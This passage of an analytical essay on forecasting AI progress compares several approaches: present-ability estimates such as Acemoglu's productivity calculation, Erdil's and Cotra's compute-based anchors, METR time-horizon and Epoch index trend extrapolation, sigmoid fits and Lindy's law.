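These results are good evidence for testing models directly. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable's score of 174 was a record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A forecaster who relied on the index would have missed the 17-point gap between them in real work. But the best score also rose by 17 points in under a month, if the two rounds are comparable, so if this test shows that AI can't do a task now, that may soon change. The test is also small and covers only one employer's work. It is harsh on the models in one way because,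 unlike Epoch's own writers, they got no comments on their drafts.

### The pace of organisations

Even a model that passed every such test might change little for years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it, which is slow, and not from inventing better methods. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason, since nobody can foresee how a complicated model will behave in every setting. The health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

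Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having used AI from using it a lot. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. They think caution slows learning as well as adoption. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because losing did no harm, whereas a company can't rehearse a drug trial or an economic policy this way.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor. It adds that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using AI. The group expects them to use it to build better AI within two to ten years, after which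 present limits would no longer be relevant.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has still written the plan. The point about AI companies is much stronger, but it depends on AI being able to do their research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it can't yet. However, AI can speed up research well before it can automate it.

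Epoch's own experience suggests that, in some workplaces, lack of ability holds adoption back more than bureaucracy does. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. This example is weak evidence about hospitals, because Epoch needed no regulator's permission and a bad chart harms nobody, but many offices are more like Epoch than like a hospital.

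### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu turned present ability into a number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard result, Hulten's theorem. When some tasks become cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy times the average saving on them. For AI this gives

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving.

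For the first number, Acemoglu drew on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues and estimated that AI could substantially affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. The second, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who asked how much of such work a firm could automate at a profit. Acemoglu applied their answer to all exposed tasks over ten years. For the third he averaged two studies, one of people writing with ChatGPT and one of customer-support staff, and got a saving of 27% in labour costs. Since labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is about 15%. Then

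0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069,

or about 0.7% of extra productivity after a decade. With less rounding, Acemoglu's own figure is at most 0.66%. He thought even this might be too high, because the two studies covered tasks that are easy to learn.

The calculation is clear enough for readers to see how an improvement in AI would change the result. Only the first row of the table uses Acemoglu's inputs, and the other rows are illustrations.

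| Assumption | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's inputs, rounded | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| AI can help with twice as many tasks | 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| AI halves the cost of a task | 20% | 23% | 50% | 2.3% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 20% | 100% | 15% | 3.0% |
| All three changes together | 40% | 100% | 50% | 20% |

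Together, the changes raise the result almost thirtyfold because the numbers multiply, though no single change makes it dramatic. Hulten's theorem is a poor approximation for changes that large. Broader skills raise the first number. Lower prices raise the second, as does greater reliability, because firms then pay fewer people to check the output. The third depends on whether AI assists a worker or does the work itself. Acemoglu's figure of 27% is for assistance from an early generation of models.

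The estimate has many critics, including Ege Erdil, and its weakest point is that its inputs date from about 2023 while its conclusion covers a decade. The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, shows how quickly such inputs can become outdated. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These are complete projects, so a client who accepts the result saves most of the labour rather than a quarter of it. However, the projects come with a full brief, which much office work lacks.

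Someone who reasons from present abilities could accept all this and redo the calculation with new inputs. But the formula leaves out things that nobody produces today, such as a new drug or a proof that mathematicians have failed to find for a century.

### Large claims from present ability alone

For years, people who judged AI by its present abilities reached conclusions similar to those of sceptics, so the two positions are easy to confuse. In late 2026 their conclusions differ. Levent Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, ran past 250,000 pages when drafted in ordinary prose, as Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it compiled within hours of its release.

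Days later, Anthropic published a Claude model's proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science (Linford, 2026, *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*). Earlier that month, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. The written version is 1,147 pages long (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

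These proofs are enough to conclude that AI can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, without extrapolating from a trend. Someone who followed C4 in 2025, and credited AI only with abilities it had shown, would not have predicted them. By the same rule, that person must now accept that AI can create new knowledge. People who judge AI this way are rarely wrong about what it can do, but they are late to recognize new abilities.

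Under the rule, a forecaster still can't infer from an AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis that it can do everything easier. Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check the answer, and in the same month no model met Epoch's standard for any of its tasks. Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

From using Fable 5.2 before its launch, Mollick (2026) concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it was "almost" AGI, which he defined as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, in which the computer is only one part. Even among the tasks it covers, he found important areas where the model fell well behind people. These gaps are no longer simple mistakes or invented facts, and he finds them harder to describe.

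## The case for reasoning from how hard each task is

Both arguments so far start from AI's latest results or their trend over time. Neither helps much with a task that AI can't do at all, because the results are all zero and show no trend. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a piece for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ege Erdil (2025) starts from the task instead. He asks how much computing power, training data and feedback it would take to automate the task, and when developers will have that much.

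Erdil still thinks that extending the trend is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it already does passably. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, so someone who only extends trends will badly underestimate that value. He considers Acemoglu's estimate reasonable for a technology one could call "LLMs, but better", which is not what he expects AI to be in ten years.

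### Forecasts that went wrong

Erdil gives four examples of forecasters who gave too much weight to what AI could do in their day. The first is Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, who guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that his own area, reasoning with probabilities, had come 5–10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed, and none had noticed any acceleration. If 5% takes 20 years, the whole distance takes 400, and Hanson concluded that at least a century remained. He kept asking experts until 2017. Melanie Mitchell put progress in analogical reasoning at 5%, and Claire Cardie put progress in language processing at 20%.

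The answer depends heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied Hanson's arithmetic to the replies of his 15 or so experts and got a median of 372 years from 2020. Applied to 107 replies from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the same arithmetic gave 36 years. Two-thirds of that survey's respondents thought progress was speeding up, which the arithmetic does not account for.

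The second example is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), a well-known study of which jobs computers might take over. Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Neural networks proved this wrong, since nobody writes their rules. Erdil's choice of sentence is a little unfair, though, because two pages later Frey and Osborne say that computers are no longer confined to tasks with written rules and are spreading to any work for which large datasets exist. They point out that only ten years earlier, economists had classed driving through city traffic and reading handwritten cheques as tasks that couldn't be reduced to explicit rules.

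Erdil's third example is the view of AI systems as "prediction machines". Between 2012 and 2019, the leading systems learned from labelled examples how to label new ones, and some economists concluded that AI would mainly lower the cost of prediction. They were right about the method, since language models also learn by predicting, but they did not foresee that predicting text well enough would yield working software.

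The last example is a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. It doesn't include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

These examples count more against the capability argument than against the trajectory argument. Only Hanson extrapolated from a rate of progress, and he did so linearly from people's impressions, whereas Aschenbrenner extrapolated exponential growth in estimated compute. The other three took AI's current form as a guide to its future form.

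Forecasting from the brain's computing power has failed too. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 1999, putting the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second and applying Moore's law. He arrived at 2029, a forecast that looks much better today.

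### What the brain shows to be enough

People can do every cognitive task that people do, so whatever resources a brain uses must be sufficient. From this Erdil derives four conditions that would together let a neural network match a person at any such task:

1. It runs on 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what researchers estimate the brain performs.
2. Its training takes 10²⁴ operations, because a person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30.
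3. Its training algorithm is much smaller than 100 megabytes, and finding that algorithm takes much less than 10⁴⁵ operations.
4. It gets as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

The third condition treats evolution as a search that found the brain's way of learning. The genome limits how long the description of that method can be. Thermodynamics limits the search by capping how much useful computation could have taken place over the whole of evolution.

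Erdil estimates that developers already meet the other three conditions for most tasks. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations only around 2023. Since AI still fell short of people in many areas, he infers that developers lack an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does. Patel's complaint that models don't get better at a job is consistent with this.

The same reasoning suggests that AI will first master tasks where it has plenty of data and where the brain's algorithms are not especially good. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but hardly any time to improve scientific reasoning. Erdil therefore expected science to be open to automation, whereas Eloundou and colleagues had treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist language models. AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 support Erdil, but the models' poor results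 on Epoch's research tasks suggest that his case is weaker for other parts of science.

### The odds of finding the algorithm by 2030

To put a number on this, Erdil treats AI research as a search for the missing algorithm. Nobody knows how much computing the search will take, so he spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from what the field has already used up to 10⁴⁵. The search is then as likely to end between 10³⁰ and 10³¹ operations as between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴¹. He puts the total used so far at somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰, and expects it to grow about 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. The chance of success by then is

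P = orders of magnitude gained / orders of magnitude remaining.

That is 3/19, or 16%, if the field started from 10²⁶, and 3/15, or 20%, if it started from 10³⁰. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for the model being wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The upper limit is open to dispute. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10⁴ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. The table shows the result for that limit and for two invented ones, before any halving.

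| Upper limit of the search | Starting from 10²⁶ | Starting from 10³⁰ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁵ (illustration) | 33% | 60% |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra's estimate for evolution) | 20% | 27% |
| 10⁴⁵ (Erdil) | 16% | 20% |
| 10⁵⁰ (illustration) | 13% | 15% |

Changing the limit by a factor of 10,000, from Erdil's to Cotra's, adds only four to seven percentage points to the chance by 2030. The assumption of an even spread matters far more. If the probability is highest at today's level and falls in a straight line to zero at 10⁴⁵, the chance by 2030 is 29–36%. If it instead rises in a straight line from zero at today's level, the chance is 2.5–4%.

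There are arguments for both shapes. One reason to expect early success is that researchers can search more cleverly than evolution did. Cotra points out that natural selection used far larger populations than it needed and got a noisy signal of which animals were fitter. By her estimate, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar is far more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. But learning as people do may require many separate discoveries that are useless until all are in place, in which case the early part of the search would rarely succeed. The even spread is a compromise between these possibilities, and no measurement supports it.

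The halving is also hard to justify, because it assumes there's no chance of human-level AI by 2030 if the model is wrong. Erdil thinks the true figure is significantly higher than 10%, so his 10% is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training, which evolution could not do so freely, and can spread the cost of training one model over all its copies. He expects the first human-level systems to be built this way.

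### Bio Anchors

Cotra's report, usually called Bio Anchors, is the most influential forecast of this kind. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, to estimate when someone could afford to train a *transformative* model, one that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. While Erdil asks how much computing it will take to find a better algorithm, Cotra estimated how much it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, then lowered that amount for later years to account for better algorithms.

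She used six reference points from biology, and gave each a weight for how likely it was to be the right guide.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median training compute | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about 32, with an allowance for worse methods | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
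| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals' nervous systems since the first | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

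The three horizon anchors share a formula:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts.

The number of attempts grows with the size of the network. Cotra calls the seconds per attempt the effective horizon, which is how long a model must act before the developer can tell whether it did well. (METR's time horizon is a different measure.) Lengthening the effective horizon from a second to a year multiplies the compute by about 30 million, which explains nearly all of the gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

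She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because, if so little computing were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), she combined all the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

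Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. She expected progress to come from scaling compute, and she roughly foresaw how spending and chip prices would change. Yet her median in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. He traces most of the mistake to algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. Together with smaller underestimates, this led her to assume that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between those two rates on a logarithmic scale.

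Her main evidence was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. That is a 1.7-fold gain each year, well short of 3. Cotra assumed slower progress still, because she suspected that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than they would on a transformative model. Later research suggested the opposite, because matching AlexNet had become easy and few improvements were left to find, while there was much more room to improve at the frontier. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

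The error did so much damage because the forecast depended heavily on the growth rate. Suppose a transformative model needed 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest model of 2020. That would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's median was later than this because she expected growth to slow.) A tenfold error in the amount required moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster. The growth rate therefore mattered more than the stranger anchors, such as the one based mostly on worms, on which critics spent much of their effort.

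Alexander reports that the forecaster John Crox put newer figures into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, so the model also relied on a judgement about present ability. The 2030 date matches what many forecasters expected in early 2026, which is a weaker test than matching the arrival of AGI.

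The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected someone to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander doesn't think that has happened. He thinks the reasoning models of 2024 changed the trend without invalidating the method, though Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra on more practical grounds, for entering single values for quantities she was very unsure of. Her model therefore gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

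Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the biological anchors report as a way to set limits on AI timelines. That is a better use of comparisons with the brain than pinpointing a date. They give some idea of how much computing would be enough, but they can't show how soon researchers will manage with less.

### Growth in inputs without curves of scores

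Erdil's forecast depends on growing inputs as much as Aschenbrenner's does. In his calculation, only growth in cumulative compute raises the chance of success, by five to seven percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the total grew only tenfold by 2030, the chance before halving would be 5–7% instead of 16–20%. Doubts about T3, the premise that inputs will keep growing, therefore apply to his date too.

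Erdil disagrees with the trajectory argument about how to infer abilities from inputs. People who extrapolate time horizons assume that the past relation between the two will hold. He objects that past scores cover only tasks that AI could at least partly do. A new method can bring sudden gains, as reasoning models did in mathematics, and he expects many more such jumps over a decade.

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41% in 13 months, which gives some support to reasoning from task difficulty. A straight line from zero at ChatGPT's launch through the 2.5% score would not have reached 41% until around 2070. People who extend trends would reply that a straight line is the wrong fit for the bottom of an S-shaped curve, but scores that close to zero would have given them little basis for choosing any other curve.

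Erdil's approach produces forecasts that are harder to check early. A forecast that time horizons will double every seven months can turn out wrong within a year, whereas almost anything that happens before 2030 is consistent with a 10% chance of finding an unknown algorithm by then.

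## Whether trends in AI ability can be extended into the future

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress mostly rely on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen steadily for years and began rising faster around 2024. Whether they keep rising depends partly on AI progress itself and partly on how METR and Epoch AI construct the measures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

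METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. If nobody produces a usable time, an expert estimates one. AI models get the same instructions and several attempts at each task, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the human times reflect someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor; an employee who knew the code would need less time.

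For each AI model, METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. One can write it as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance that the AI completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is two hours, but if β is 0.5 it is only thirty minutes.

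An AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks about that long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the set of tasks, from 170 to 228, and estimated the rate again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times:

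| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row is the same for both sets because METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023. Anyone who extends this trend has to choose which row's rate to use. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 13 at the slowest revised rate and about 300 at the fastest.

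The measured trend also depends on the set of tasks. When METR revised its tasks, the growth rate since 2023 rose by about a quarter, although METR was measuring mostly the same models. GPT-4 did worse on the revised tasks and GPT-5 did better, with its horizon rising from 138 to 214 minutes, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It considers them an improvement, but had no strict rule for which tasks to include.

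### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the speed-up of 2024

The ECI doesn't depend on human timings, so it is a useful check on METR's curve. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models that don't reason before answering improved by only 6 points a year. A straight line on the ECI is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

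To estimate when progress sped up, Epoch AI used the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tested 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the trend line, and 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. When Epoch resampled the data and repeated the fit, the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. So progress almost certainly sped up, but the date is approximate. The same method gives a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

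A closer fit to past data doesn't guarantee better forecasts, since adding a bend to a line can hardly make it fit worse. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. On three of four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no tools, conditions that developers have not been training models for. The acceleration may therefore be limited to tasks like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

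Epoch's test did not compare acceleration with an S-shaped curve, because none of its eight curves approaches a ceiling. Two of them could bend towards slower growth, so the test could still have detected a slowdown.

A later result provided a small test of the 14-point ECI trend that Epoch fitted to data from 1 September 2026. No model in that data had beaten the score of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June, and by the end of August the record was about 2.5 points below the trend line, which a sceptic might reasonably have called the start of a plateau. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, when the trend line was at 168 and Epoch's 90% prediction interval ran from 164 to 174. Neither three months without a record nor one model at the top of the interval is enough to establish that the trend has slowed or sped up.

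Other evidence of a further speed-up comes from one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had unusual access to internal information, but outsiders can't check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

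### A sigmoid fitted to 15 models

Nobody thinks that time horizons can double for ever. The dispute is over whether the data already contain signs of the slowdown, and the best-known attempt to find them is the University of Pennsylvania preprint that Hammond considered debunked. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

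h = γ / (1 + e^−(a + bd)),

where h is a model's time horizon, d is its release date, and γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The fit put the turning point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. That was eight months before they published.

The curve fitted the 15 models closely, with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential. Ge and colleagues measured these errors on the same models they used to fit the curve, and the sigmoid has one more adjustable number than the exponential.

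A bigger problem with the comparison is that Ge and colleagues judged both curves by errors in the time horizon itself, which their sigmoid was fitted to minimise, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the *logarithm* of the horizon. If a curve misses horizons of 4 minutes and 160 minutes by 10% each, the two errors are the same size in logarithms. In minutes they are 0.4 and 16, and after squaring, the second counts 1,600 times as much as the first. A fit to raw times therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and a curve that stays near zero until 2024 is barely penalised for missing the earlier ones by a large factor. METR's fit gives a 10% error on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, the same weight as a 10% error on the latest model.

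Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is not fair, and they present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative rather than a rebuttal. The errors are therefore weak evidence for either curve. Predictions are a better test, and the sigmoid implies a fairly definite one. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, in this case June 2025. METR's figures at the time for the models on either side of that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

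METR had already measured a model above that. In December 2025 it put Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15, at 4.8 hours, though with an interval wide enough to include three. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours. (METR first published 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March.) In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is more than twice the sigmoid's ceiling. Part of the difference comes from METR's new tasks, which raised the scores of recent models. But redrawing the curve through the revised figures for o3 and GPT-5 raises the ceiling to only five or six hours.

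That refutes the simple sigmoid, but Mythos does not refute the second model in the same preprint, which treats overall ability as the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Ge and colleagues put the first turning point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. When several such curves are multiplied, each rising as the previous one flattens, the product can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving, and it levels off after the last. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it, so measurements from the spring could not have distinguished the two.

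Evidence from the autumn also counts against the second model, though less decisively. The ECI record set in November was above trend. METR released an updated time-horizon plot that month, with much longer tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. The preprint's explanation of why the curve has been so smooth is the part that still stands. If the trend consists of separate methods that each run out, then extending it assumes that researchers will find the next one in time, which the past curve can't show.

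The lack of a visible slowdown is only weak evidence that the trend will continue. An exponential that matches a sigmoid in its early stages will later overshoot it by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the ceiling that the sigmoid has reached. The exponential is 11% too high when the sigmoid is at a tenth of its ceiling, 33% too high at a quarter, and double the true value at half. METR's estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement would barely reveal the difference until AI was already halfway to its limit. METR declines to fit a logistic trend because, when the data cover only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in them produce very different ceilings.

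### What the hours mean

Time horizons become less informative as AI improves, because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. None of those tasks was longer than about 30 hours. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those 31.

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its results depended on statistical choices. Excluding public tasks, which might have leaked into training, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the change came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that type of work. Counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes also lowered its 50% horizon, from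 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve the model's record. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a trivial task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%.

The human times are noisy as well. METR found that four out of five expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks in a noisy list tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

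These errors are a serious problem for judging what Opus 4.6 can do, but much less so for estimating the trend. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes to 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings in 1,059 days, or one every 138 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 7 hours and 11 minutes, about 40% lower, the doubling time would be 153 days, about a tenth longer.

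A more serious objection is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. METR's curve treats them as equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human. It rises fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Their method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they tried.

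Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their own estimates of each AI's underlying ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of software ability, with hours as an incidental unit. The distinction between ability and hours hardly matters for describing past progress. But forecasting when AI will complete a month's work requires converting ability into hours well beyond the longest task in the data, and there is no reason to expect the conversion to stay the same there. Even if ability improves steadily, difficulty might rise steeply after 30 hours because long projects require some skill that short ones don't, or it might flatten again, in which case AI would progress quickly from week-long tasks to month-long ones.

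Time horizons measured on benchmark tasks may also not match those for real work. METR's original tasks had clear instructions, and a program marked the results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons at 80% reliability with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI's use inside the two companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of about five doublings. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts ECI scores into time horizons that METR never measured. If the horizon for work inside the companies were growing at the benchmark's pace, it would lag by 15 to 23 months, and the trend would still be a usable guide. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues,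 the benchmark trend overstates how fast the horizon for real work is growing, as well as its length.

METR's November update tried to deal with some of this by adding open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use, and Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

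### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that even someone who distrusts every explanation of AI progress, and knows only that the trend has lasted for some time, should not expect it to stop now. He proposes Lindy's law as the default, which holds that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that it ends within the next two years.

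The number follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let T be its total length in years. The fraction that has already passed, 7/T, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts longer than t years if that fraction is below 7/t, so

P(T > t) = 7/t, for t of at least 7.

This is a Pareto distribution. The chance of reaching nine years is 7/9, and the chance of ending before then is

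1 − 7/9 = 22%.

The median is the value of t at which 7/t equals one half. That is 14 years in total, or seven more. Alexander describes the seven years as what to expect "on average", but this is true only of the median. To get the mean number of further years, one adds up the chance of surviving each future moment:

∫₀^∞ 7/(7 + s) ds = ∞.

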